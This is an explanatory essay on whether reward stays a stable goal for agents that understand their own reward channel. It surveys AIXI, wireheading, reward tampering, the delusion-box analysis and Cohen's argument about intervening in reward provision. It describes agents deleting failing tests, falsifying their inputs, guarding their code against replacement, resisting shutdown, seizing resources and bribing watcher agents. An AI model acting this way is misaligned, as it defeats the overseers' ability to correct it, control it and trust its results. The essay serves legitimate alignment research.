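# Whether reward remains a stable target for an agent that understands its own reward channel

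## What is a reward signal, and what would make it a stable target?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The score is a number called the reward, and the training process uses it to adjust the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Textbook problems take the reward as given, but in practice something physical has to produce it, such as a memory register in a computer, a person typing a rating, or a second program that predicts what such a person would type. A program that learns enough about the world can learn about these things too, including that it might be able to affect them. Since at least 2011, researchers have argued over whether "get reward" still names one definite goal for such a program, and whether the program would keep pursuing it. The early arguments were about idealised mathematical agents, and recent ones are about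 language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

### The textbook picture

The program under training is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or an error message, and picks an action. The environment answers with a new observation and a reward. An episode is one complete run of this exchange, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze, after which the next run starts afresh. In chess all the moves of an episode share a single reward, for instance +1 for a win, which arrives at the end. Other tasks pay out at many steps, so the theory has the agent maximise a sum of later rewards, the return, in which distant rewards count for less:

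$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.81 to the return.

Many training methods compare each reward with a running average of past rewards. If the reward is above the average, the update makes the actions that led to it more probable, and if it is below, less probable. The learning rule uses reward to set the size and direction of each change to the agent, while the theory treats reward as what the agent is trying to get. Reward can change an agent without becoming its goal, and researchers disagree about whether agents trained this way end up aiming at reward.

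By convention, the computation of the reward is part of the environment, even when it runs on hardware inside the same robot as the agent. Reward defines the task, so an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task left. The convention limits what the agent can control but not what it can know. A chess program can have an exact definition of a win and still lose. A problem arises when knowing how the reward is computed also lets the agent control it.

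### An ideal agent outside its world

The purest version of the textbook picture is AIXI, an ideal reinforcement learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. No computer could run it exactly. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its rule for choosing the action at step $k$, which in condensed notation reads:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m}r_i\Big)\,W(x_{1:m})$$

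Here $x_i$ is short for $o_i r_i$, the observation and the reward that arrive at step $i$, and $W$ is the weight that AIXI gives to a whole sequence of them:

$$W(x_{1:m})=\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each program $q$ is a hypothesis about the environment, and $q(a_{1:m})$ is the output of a universal computer running that program on the agent's actions. The sum includes only programs that reproduce everything the agent has perceived so far. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival gets about a thousandth of the weight. In the rule for choosing actions, the large bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life at step $m$. The version in *Quantum AIXI* (2025) also discounts later rewards, as the return does. The sums and maxima alternate, averaging over what the agent may perceive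 and selecting the best action at each step.

AIXI receives the observation and reward, $o_k r_k$, together as one input. Whatever sends the reward is part of the environment, and AIXI can act on it. But nothing in the formula represents AIXI's own end of the reward channel as an object that could break, move or change. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses the buttons and has no reason to think that the game is also running the player.

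A real agent is part of the world it acts on. According to *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), such an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, and it is smaller than its environment, so it cannot hold a full model of it. It can also reason about and alter itself, and it is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it. The register that holds its reward is therefore another piece of hardware, which the agent may find, inspect and perhaps write to. A second copy of the agent may also be running elsewhere with its own register, in which case "my reward" is ambiguous unless something specifies which register is meant.

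There is no settled theory of embedded agents. The most direct way to repair AIXI is to have the agent treat its own actions as generated by the same rules as its inputs. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this version can fail to learn an environment that only repeats the agent's last action, if an adversary picks the actions. It is not known whether the agent also fails when it picks them itself. Results about AIXI are therefore suggestive for embedded agents but do not automatically apply to them.

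### A coding agent and its reward channel

Suppose a company is training a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs programs. The company would like people to judge every solution, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes human ratings as "costly, slow, and inconsistent." So developers collect a limited number of judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human ratings. Its output then serves as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers fine-tune a language model on good examples, fit a reward model to human comparisons of its answers, and then optimise the language model against the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. In production, they repeat this process many times.

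Comparisons between two answers are the commonest kind of judgement. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) works with separate ratings, where a teacher puts each piece of behaviour into one of a few grades and the reward model learns to match the spread of grades. With ratings of that kind, the company's chain looks like this:

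1. The agent gets a programming task, edits files, runs code and submits a solution.
2. A rater reads a sample of solutions and scores each from 1 to 5. The human rating lies here.
3. A training run fits a reward model to those scores. The learned model lies here.
4. The reward model reads a new solution and outputs a number, say 0.8.
5. A script writes 0.8 to a log on one of the company's machines. The register lies here.
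6. The training program reads 0.8 from the log and updates the agent's weights, the internal numbers that fix how the agent behaves.

The reward channel is the whole physical chain from the submitted solution to the update. The grader is whatever does the scoring, whether a rater, a reward model or a simpler program.

In most episodes, no person looks at the solution. The reward model, trained on past ratings, scores code that the rater never saw. The reward model outputs the number 0.8, the log stores it, and the training program holds it while computing the update. These three values normally agree, so nobody at the company needs to decide which of them is "the" reward.

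Another difference is that AIXI receives its reward as input, while the coding agent usually never sees the 0.8. The training process uses that number to change the agent's weights, and the agent can know of it only indirectly, from what it has read about how companies train language models or from files it comes across while working.

### Why a number looks like a safe thing to want

An agent's goal refers to things in its world model, which is its account of what exists and how those things behave. If the agent replaces that model, the new one may no longer contain the terms used in the goal. This is called an ontological crisis. For example, an agent whose goal is to save as many souls as possible might arrive at a better theory of people that contains bodies, brains and memories but no souls. Nothing in the new model matches what the goal refers to, so the agent has neither achieved the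 goal nor failed at it. De Blanc (2011) observed in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that such an agent must translate its goal before it can plan, and offered a method for doing so.

Reward seems to avoid the problem. If the goal is a high number in the input, the agent's beliefs about what causes the input don't matter. It may believe in solid matter, then in atoms, then in quantum fields, and the input is still 0.8. De Blanc makes this point about AIXI: the possible sequences of inputs are the only part of the agent's model that stays fixed as its beliefs change.

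De Blanc nonetheless found the solution unsatisfactory, because people who build agents care about changes in the world. Reward is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may manipulate the system that gives it out. De Blanc was questioning whether reward is a good target, while accepting that it is at least a clear one.

For an embedded agent, the clarity of reward as a target is also open to doubt. AIXI's mathematical definition fixes its input, but an embedded agent's input is a physical thing, and a better world model will redescribe it. What used to be "the number I receive" becomes a voltage, an address in memory, or one of two registers. The coding agent has no reward in its input at all, so if it aims at reward, it has to identify reward in its world model like any other object. Aiming at reward was supposed to avoid the need to translate the goal into a new world model, but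 the agent may have to do that after all.

### Three ways a target can hold or fail

"Stable" here covers three properties, and a target can have some without the others. It is defined if it has a value in every situation the agent can conceive, determinate if it picks out only one thing, and persistent if the agent keeps pursuing it after learning what it is.

The target of the agent that saves souls is undefined under its new theory, because no situation in that theory has a number of souls saved. A coding agent that wants a high number in the company's log has a more ordinary problem. Its target is one number in one file, but that doesn't settle what its reward is in the week after training ends, when the script no longer runs and nobody writes to the log. The reward could be zero, or there could be no reward at all. The difference matters in practice because, if rewards during training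 are often negative, a zero would be worth pursuing, while the agent cannot compare "no reward" with anything.

A target can also have a value in every situation and still be ambiguous. Suppose a bug in the script writes 0.2 to the log whenever the reward model outputs 0.8. The model's output and the log entry both have values, so an agent that wants "reward" could pursue either, and would act differently depending on which it chose. More data about the system would not settle the choice, because the agent already knows every relevant fact about it.

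Whether a target persists depends more on the agent than on the target. Someone who plays a game for months to reach the top of its leaderboard may lose interest on learning that the developer shuffles the top ten at random, even though the leaderboard is still well defined and there is still only one. A target can also persist without being determinate. Four organisations each recognise their own world champions in boxing, and boxers who know this still want to be world champion.

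The three tests don't measure whether the target is worth having. An agent that endlessly writes the maximum value into a log might pass all of them without producing any software.

### Wireheading, tampering and gaming

An agent can score well without doing what its designers wanted, and only some of the ways to do this involve the reward channel. Wireheading, the oldest term for the problem, means obtaining reward by acting on the reward channel instead of doing what the reward was meant to measure. The name goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres pressed a lever for stimulation and neglected food. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) illustrates wireheading with chess. An agent with a goal about the board tries to reach a winning position, while an agent that maximises reward tries to make its sensors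 report the highest reward.

In a 2012 article, Hutter lists "hacking the reward system" among the open questions about AIXI, alongside taking drugs. He guesses "likely no", because an agent that did so would soon die and collect little reward in the long run. Demski and Garrabrant expect the opposite. They argue that if programmers reward AIXI by pressing a button, seizing the button works better than figuring out what the programmers want. The disagreement depends on whether the agent can take control of its reward and also survive to collect it, and a capable agent could presumably plan for both.

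*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates the reward that designers intend from the reward that the agent receives, and examines how an agent might break the link between them. Its main example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The intended reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. In one version, two floor tiles store the reward for a rock and the reward for a diamond, and stepping on a tile flips its value between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward maximiser does best by setting both tiles to +1 and then pushing everything into the goal area, which is tampering with the reward function. In another version, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds over its own field of view, and it does best by covering the view with them and standing by the goal. This is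 tampering with the function's inputs. The paper puts the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it receives them, in the same category. When designers learn the reward function from human feedback, the agent can also alter the feedback.

Specification gaming does not alter any of this. Suppose the grid's designer had given one point each time a diamond entered the goal area. An agent could then keep earning points by pushing a single diamond in and out. The reward function would be working as written, and the fault would be in the designer's specification.

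The difference between gaming and tampering is easy to see when tests replace the rater. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes training in which a coding agent's reward is the share of tests that its code passes. The guide lists as an advantage that nobody can fool a test suite, assuming the tests are well written. But an agent that can read the tests may game them by submitting a program that returns the expected answers without computing anything. If the agent can edit the tests, it may tamper with them by deleting the ones it fails, and writing the tests well doesn't prevent that. Gaming also requires much less of the agent, which only has to find a solution that scores well and need not know that a reward channel exists.

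Tampering and wireheading overlap but are not the same. Everitt and colleagues count blocking an update to the reward function as tampering, though an agent might do this to protect its current goal rather than to gain more reward. An agent can also wirehead without obvious tampering. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two models of seven to eight billion parameters do a task and then grade their own work. The models' own grades set the reward in one condition, and an outside measure of quality set it in another. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised news articles with its own grade as the reward, it soon earned about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. Quality reached about 0.20 when the outside measure set the reward.

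The reward function did not change in that experiment. Africa and Ting had made the grade the reward, and a top grade was always available, so training moved the models towards it. Incentives explained only part of the inflation. On summaries, grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they counted as the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. The models also did not need to understand their situation, because each update would have raised the odds of a high grade whether or not a model knew what its grade was for.

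## What does a reward maximiser do when it can write its own inputs?

Training pushed the models that graded their own summaries towards high grades. An agent that plans ahead could raise its reward deliberately, by working out what the reward depends on and changing that. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined this possibility for four idealised agents modelled on AIXI. They first gave each agent control over its own inputs, then also let the outside world change its code.

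In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a text dated January 2003, Hutter (2007) warned that a sufficiently intelligent agent might raise its reward by manipulating or threatening its human teachers. According to LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list in January 2005 that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to teach it. Ring and Orseau later added a precise model, in which one can check which agents would do this and when.

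### A box between the agent and its world

Ring and Orseau split the environment in two. The inner environment contains everything the designers care about, and at each step it puts out a true observation, $o^e_t$. The delusion box lies between the inner environment and the agent, and turns the true observation into the one that the agent receives, $o_t$:

$$o_t=d(a_t,o^e_t)$$

The function $d$ is a program that the agent writes. Each action therefore has two parts, $a_t=\langle d_t,a^e_t\rangle$. The agent sends the program $d_t$ to the box and the ordinary action $a^e_t$ to the inner environment. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

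For example, a warehouse robot might observe a camera image and a reward between 0 and 1. When it drops a crate, the inner environment outputs an image of the broken crate and a reward of 0.2. The starting program passes both to the robot unchanged. If the robot has sent the box a program that changes only the reward, setting it to 1, it receives the same image with a reward of 1.

The delusion box stands in for any shortcut that lets an agent write its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues the reward. Ring and Orseau first describe a milder case, in which a robot rewarded for moving forward without hitting anything learns to drive in circles. That robot is gaming its reward function but still has to drive, whereas a robot with a delusion box could get its reward while standing still.

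Ring and Orseau make two simplifications. The inner environment cannot see the box's program, so nobody in the warehouse notices the change or reacts to it. They also assume that the agent, which doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, has explored enough to believe in the box as strongly as their arguments require.

### How the agents choose

All four agents pick their actions with the same three equations:

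$$a_h=\arg\max_{a}\,v_t(ha)$$

$$v_t(ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}\,v_t(ha)$$

The history $h$ lists everything the agent has done and received, and $|h|$ is its length. As in AIXI's rule, the agent picks the best action at each step, averaging over possible observations with probabilities $\rho(o\mid ha)$. The value $v_t$ adds up utilities $u(h)$, whereas AIXI's rule adds up rewards. The weight $w(t,k)$ sets how much step $k$ counts when the agent plans at step $t$. If $u$ is the reward and $\rho$ favours short programs in the way described earlier, the agent is AIXI.

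The agents differ only in $u$ and $w$. In every case $u$ is a function of the history, which contains the observations that came out of the box. The true observation $o^e_t$ does not appear in these equations. It can affect the agent's choices only through its effect on the observations the agent receives, now or later.

### The reward agent and its threshold

The reinforcement-learning agent treats part of each observation as a reward, and its utility is that reward: $u(h)=r_{|h|}$. It gives equal weight to the steps within a fixed horizon of length $m$ and none to later ones, so it maximises expected total reward over that horizon. Suppose it would average 0.5 per step without the box, for a total of 5 over ten steps. Setting the box to 1 would raise that total to 10, so an agent that is certain of the box's effect will use it.

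An agent that is unsure has to weigh the chance that there is no box. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box, and let $\bar r$ be the reward it expects per step if it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau compare the two options under assumptions that favour honesty. Suppose that trying to use a box that isn't there earns nothing at all. The value of trying, per step, is then at least

$$v(\text{yes})>P\cdot 1+(1-P)\cdot 0=P$$

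Suppose also that, in a world without a box, honest work would earn the maximum of 1. The value of leaving the box alone is then at most

$$v(\text{no})<P\,\bar r+(1-P)\cdot 1=1-P(1-\bar r)$$

The agent certainly uses the box once the lower limit on the first value passes the upper limit on the second. That happens when $P>1-P(1-\bar r)$, which rearranges to

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that gets half of the possible reward from honest work ($\bar r=0.5$) will switch by the time its confidence in the box reaches the threshold of $1/1.5$, or about 0.67. An agent that gets 90% of the possible reward ($\bar r=0.9$) may not switch until its confidence reaches $1/1.1$, or about 0.91.

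These figures are the latest points at which the agent would switch, and it might switch much earlier. It could try the box for a single step and see whether a reward of 1 arrives. Suppose it plans over 100 steps, honest work earns 0.5 per step whether or not the box exists, and a failed try earns nothing for that step. Honest work then earns 50 in total. Trying the box earns 100 if it exists and 49.5 if it doesn't, so trying has the higher expected reward once the agent thinks the probability that the box exists is above about 1%. If honest work earns 0.9 per step, the threshold is about 8%.

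Raising the reward for honest work delays the switch, because the threshold rises with $\bar r$, but does not prevent it. An agent that is sure the box gives a reward of 1 will prefer it to honest work that earns any less. If honest work always earns 1, the agent has no reason to improve at it.

Making the agent more careful about changes to itself wouldn't help either. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will serve its utility function. Ring and Orseau note that this design would not stop an agent from using the box. If the agent's utility function is the reward it receives, a proof that using the box serves that function would be correct.

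The agent's behaviour has been compared to drug use, but it need not distort the agent's perception. The robot can set its reward to 1 and leave the camera image untouched, so it still sees the warehouse and can reason about it.

### Three agents without a reward

A goal-seeking agent has a goal about the world rather than a number to maximise, but it judges success from its observations alone. Its utility function is $u(h)=g(o_1,\dots,o_{|h|})$, which equals 1 at the step when the agent achieves its goal and 0 at every other step. If the goal is "twenty crates on the shelf", the agent tests for it by checking for some sequence of camera images. It can achieve the goal only once, and its weights, $w(t,k)=2^{t-k}$, halve the value of success with each step of delay.

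Let the shortest sequence of observations that passes the test have length $|o^+|$, and let the honest route take $l$ actions. Feeding the agent that sequence through the box is worth more than $P\cdot 2^{-|o^+|}$, and the honest route is worth less than $2^{-l}$. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

$$P>2^{|o^+|-l}$$

If stacking the crates takes 20 steps and ten images would pass the test, the threshold is $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand. It is this low largely because the discount is steep. If each step of delay reduced the value by only 1%, the same ten-step saving would give a threshold of about 0.90. On this argument, the agent has a reason to cheat only if showing the images takes less time than stacking the crates.

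The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for each correct prediction of its next observation, and it has the same kind of horizon as the reward agent. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the weight on the remaining environments, so the agent needs roughly $-\log_2\rho(q)$ errors to settle on an environment $q$ with prior weight $\rho(q)$. If its prior weight is $2^{-1000}$ on its exact environment and $2^{-20}$ on all environments that contain some delusion box, it needs about 1,000 errors to learn exactly how its world works but only about 20 to become convinced that it has a box. Once it gives a box more than even odds, it programs the box to output something trivially predictable, such as an endless run of blank images, and stops learning about the world outside.

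The goal and prediction agents harm themselves more than the reward agent does. They have to replace their observations with invented ones, so they can no longer observe their environment, while the reward agent only has to falsify its reward.

The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility is $u(h)=-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environments that fit its history. It counts only the utility $m$ steps ahead, so it tries to rule out as many environments, by weight, as it can by then. It learns most from observations it can't predict, and it can predict the box's output because it wrote the program. A try or two can establish that a box exists, but to find out which of the many environments with a box it is in, the agent has to observe the inner environment, which it can't do while using the box.

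Ring and Orseau claim only that an optimal knowledge-seeking agent, which plans with full knowledge of the environment, will not *consistently* use the box. They expect a learning agent to approach the same behaviour in time. They also suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. That depends on what the intelligence is for, because a knowledge-seeking robot would examine the crates, the shelves and the wiring but have no reason to stack anything.

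The exception helps locate the cause of the problem. The knowledge agent's utility is also a function of its history, so that feature alone doesn't lead an agent to use the box. The other three agents get utility from inputs they can produce themselves: a 1, a set of images, or a predictable pattern. The knowledge agent gets utility from new information, which it can't produce by writing its own inputs.

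### When the world can rewrite the agent

Nothing that happens in the inner environment can stop the agents described so far from acting, so they can set the box and ignore everything else. But people can switch off a physical machine or replace its software, and *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent with versatile actuators, such as arms and fingers, can in principle modify itself.

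*Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) took the first step towards including this by letting the agent change its own code. The environment could read that code but not write it. Such an agent is mortal in a limited sense, because it can turn itself into a program that no longer optimises anything. In a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit, the agent is offered an extremely high reward, higher than any other available, if it turns itself into a program that only ever takes one default action. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the answer for an agent that maximises utility is to accept. If the agent has misjudged the offer, it ends up with very little and can no longer do anything about it.

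In the second half of the delusion-box paper, the environment can write the code as well. The agent's program is now stored in the inner environment, and an imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside runs it. An action has three parts, $\langle d_t,a^e_t,c'_t\rangle$, the last being the code that the agent proposes for its own next step. The environment returns the code $c_t$ that will actually run, which may be different. The agent's way of valuing an action changes accordingly:

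$$v_t(h,a)=\sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\Big[w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t\big(h',c(h')\big)\Big],\qquad h'=hao$$

The term $o''$ is the part of the observation that comes through the box. In the earlier equations, the agent assumed that it would also choose the best action at the next step. Here, $c(h')$ stands for whatever action the new code would choose. The agent foresees what its successor will do and judges the results by its own present utility function.

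Everitt, Filan and colleagues later concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless exactly when an agent evaluates the future in this way. By "harmless" they mean that the agent keeps serving its current utility function. A reward agent's utility function is the reward it receives, so the safeguard keeps the agent pursuing the number in its input.

### Why the reward agent guards itself

To see what this agent would do with a box, Ring and Orseau compare it to a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They consider a special case with only two possible programs. One is the agent's original code, $c_0$. The other is a simpleton, $A_0$, which always takes the same action, sets the box to output 0 and leaves itself in place. They also assume the box can pass on the whole true observation alongside the altered reward.

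Under these conditions the two agents have the same utility at every step. As long as the reward agent's original code is running, the agent acts optimally and sets the box to 1, so it receives a reward of 1. If the simpleton is running, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is intact, which is also when the survival agent's utility is 1. The two agents also have the same horizon, so the same plans are optimal for both.

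An agent that plans over 100 steps and keeps its code for 40 of them collects a total reward of 40. The reward per step is already at the maximum, so the agent's work in the warehouse can increase the total only by helping it keep its code for more steps. The robot might well go on stacking crates if its operators would otherwise replace its software, and it would stop once they could no longer do so.

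Hutter guessed that AIXI would not hack its reward, because it would soon die if it did. On this view, reward hacking distracts an agent from danger, as drugs distract a person. That is a fair description of Ring and Orseau's goal and prediction agents, but their reward agent can take the maximum reward and still watch for threats.

The word "survival" can mislead, though, because the agent is protecting its future rewards. It defends its code here only because the one alternative program sets those rewards to zero. If the warehouse operators could install a third program that also kept the box at 1, the agent would not object to that program taking over. For the same reason, a reward maximiser gives up its own code in the Simpleton Gambit, where becoming the simpleton does not reduce its reward.

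The range of the rewards matters too. Suppose they ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, and the simpleton still set the box to 0. The reward agent could then get at most 0 per step, and it would get the same if it were replaced, so it would have no reason to resist. In an ordinary task of fixed length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, but here it can remove the agent's reason to guard its code.

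Both agents protect their code in the same way, but only the reward agent needs the box. A plan that is optimal for the reward agent is therefore also optimal for the survival agent, but the reverse does not always hold, because a survival agent loses nothing by leaving the reward in the box at 0.2.

### Mortality and the other agents

An agent that uses the delusion box to replace its observations may fail to notice threats. The goal agent needs false observations to satisfy its goal through the box, but it needs true ones to stay alive. Ring and Orseau expect it either to pursue the goal honestly or to look first for a safe state in which it can use the box undisturbed. It might reach such a state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The box becomes more attractive if honest pursuit is dangerous.

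The prediction agent faces a harder trade-off. In its version of the special case, the simpleton makes the box pass everything through unaltered, which in a complex world leads to a long run of wrong predictions. So the agent wants to keep its code, as the survival agent does. But to learn about dangers, it has to receive observations it can't yet predict, and each of those lowers its utility. Ring and Orseau suspect it would still find the box appealing.

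The knowledge agent has goals beyond survival. Ring and Orseau illustrate this with a simpler, related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation surprises it. This agent has to stay intelligent to be surprised, so it has a reason to protect its code. But staying intelligent doesn't guarantee surprises, so it also has to look for them.

A pure survival agent can also be too careful. Suppose one of its actions causes the environment to delete the agent's code for a single step and then restore it. Once the agent thinks this is likely enough, it will never try the action again, so it won't find out if the danger later disappears. Ring and Orseau take this reasoning from an earlier result about AIXI, but it creates a problem for their own argument. An agent that can stop exploring for good might do so before it discovers that it has a delusion box, and they assume this hasn't happened.

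### How much the argument settles

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", rather than presenting theorems and proofs. The lack of formal proof matters little for the reward agent. An agent that maximises a number it receives, and that can set that number, will set it high, and the threshold follows from two lines of algebra. The survival result is a proof for one special case, in which the agent already knows its environment and only two programs exist. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would come to behave the same way. The claims about the mortal goal and prediction agents are informed guesses.

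Because rewards have a maximum of 1, the agent can finish raising its reward and turn to guarding it. If the reward could be any number, the box would have no best setting. The agent could always gain by writing a larger number, and it might want more memory to hold more digits. It would still have reason to protect itself, but it would no longer be equivalent to an agent that only wants to survive.

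The agents are also only partly embedded. Their code can change, but a computer outside the world runs it, and they remember their whole history perfectly. Orseau and Ring removed both idealisations in later work. In one paper they treated memory as part of the environment, so the environment can alter it, and showed that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. In another, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), they let the environment carry out all of the agent's computations.

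Within the 2011 model, reward holds up well as a target. It is always defined, because every history the agent can imagine ends in an observation that includes a reward, even the histories in which a simpleton has taken over. It also persists after the agent discovers the box, which gives the agent a better way to get the reward it was already maximising, for as long as its code lasts. But the reward no longer serves the designers' purpose. They set it up so that a high number would mean stacked crates, and the agent now receives the highest number whatever happens to the crates.

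What counts as reward is also definite in this model, but only because Ring and Orseau specified it. Their utility function uses the reward that comes out of the box, which equals the reward that goes in at every step until the agent uses the box. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied that designers could instead define utility over the agent's model of its environment, which would remove the motive for using the box. An agent that had to learn from experience what its reward was, without a utility function written in advance, might not settle on the reward that comes out of the box.

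## Which part of the reward process would an agent take its reward to be?

An agent that isn't given a utility function has to infer what its reward depends on, using only a record of what it did and what reward followed.

The record may not settle the question. Take the coding agent from earlier, and suppose that the company shows it its reward after each episode and that human ratings use the same scale from 0 to 1. In an ordinary episode, the rating, the reward model's output, the log entry and the number used in the update are all 0.8. The agent could take any of the four to be its reward and would predict its past rewards equally well. The numbers differ only if something interferes with the chain. Suppose the agent submits a poor solution, worth 0.3, and gets a high reward for it anyway:

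| Candidate for "the reward" | Ordinary episode | Comments in the code fool the reward model | Agent edits the log | Agent edits the training program's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a rater would give | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The reward model's output | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The log entry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 |
| The number used in the update | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that has seen only ordinary episodes has no evidence for choosing between the rows.

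### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a capable agent would settle this question by tampering with the reward process. Their main example assumes that the problem of measuring what people want is already solved. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

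Everything the agent has seen fits at least two hypotheses about what its reward is. It could be the number on the box, which is the "distal" reading because the box is far from the agent's own computation, or the number the camera records, which is a "proximal" reading because the camera is closer to that computation. There are other proximal readings, such as the number that travels down the wire from the camera.

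An agent that accepted the distal reading would try to improve the world, since nothing else raises the number on the box. It might seek a lot of power, but by assumption it would use that power well. An agent that accepted the proximal reading would only need to control what is in front of the lens.

The agent can test the two readings by holding a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Cohen and Hutter write in an article for The Decoder that the agent would then receive the number on the paper as its reward. Because its record would now include a reward that did not match the box, it would drop the distal reading and start to maximise what the camera sees.

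In this setup, the test can only come out one way, because the agent receives whatever number reaches the end of the chain, no matter what it does to the chain. An experiment can therefore refute the distal reading, which is the one the designers intended, and an agent can keep that reading only if it never runs the experiment. But Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the hypothesis that what satisfied people was the sending of the reward itself.

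### Six assumptions

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen sets out the assumptions behind the argument. In paraphrase, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognising when information is worth paying for.
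3. It does not start out regarding the distal reading as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the readings costs little.
5. If the agent has a rich enough range of actions, some of them would let it take control of its reward and keep it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat weaker opponents in any game that it is possible to win.

Cohen supports the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds of each game to form and test hypotheses about what scores points, then use the remaining rounds to score. Cohen thinks that some difficult and valuable work in the real world has the same structure, so an agent that could not form such hypotheses would be bad at it.

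Under the first four assumptions, the agent tests the readings and adopts the proximal one. The last two explain why that would be dangerous. Holding up a sheet of paper is a poor long-term plan, because people would notice and switch the agent off. An agent with a long horizon would want to be sure that the camera records a 1 at every future step, and asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all interfere. Cohen and Hutter argue that more energy can always reduce the risk a little further. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and by the sixth assumption it would win.

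The gains from extra security soon become tiny. If the agent expects a million more steps of reward and would lose them all if its defences failed, cutting the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million is worth 0.9 of one step's reward. But an agent that only maximises reward still has no better use for the energy. Its designers could change that by making energy use reduce its reward, but on the proximal reading the agent also controls its reward.

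The interviewers on Hear This Idea asked why the agent wouldn't just overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward, since that sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that the agent would have to do both, because otherwise people would shut it down the next day. Once its reward was nearly certain, the agent would also have a reason to leave its own hardware alone, in case it broke something. It might then never learn whether its reward is the number the camera sees or the number in the memory cell. As long as the camera always sees a 1 and the wiring works, the cell also holds a 1, so the agent has no reason to find out.

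The interviewers also asked whether other advanced agents could watch over such an agent. Cohen expects a more capable agent to offer the watchers maximum reward forever in return for not interfering. Watchers willing to tamper with their own rewards would have no reason to refuse. This argument assumes the watchers have that flaw, so it does not apply to watchers designed without it.

### What a test is worth

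The third and fourth assumptions are easier to judge with numbers. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left, and honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step on either reading. The agent can spend one step testing tampering, which yields 1 if the proximal reading is true and 0 if the distal one is. It then adopts whichever policy turned out better.

Without a test, the agent earns 1,000 × 0.6 = 600. If it tests and the proximal reading is true, it earns 1 for the test and 1 for each of the other 999 steps, or 1,000 in total. If the distal reading is true, it earns nothing for the test and 999 × 0.6 = 599.4 from honest work afterwards. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to the proximal reading. Its expected total from testing is then

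$$1000\,p+599.4\,(1-p)=599.4+400.6\,p$$

This is more than 600 when

$$p>\frac{0.6}{400.6}\approx 0.0015$$

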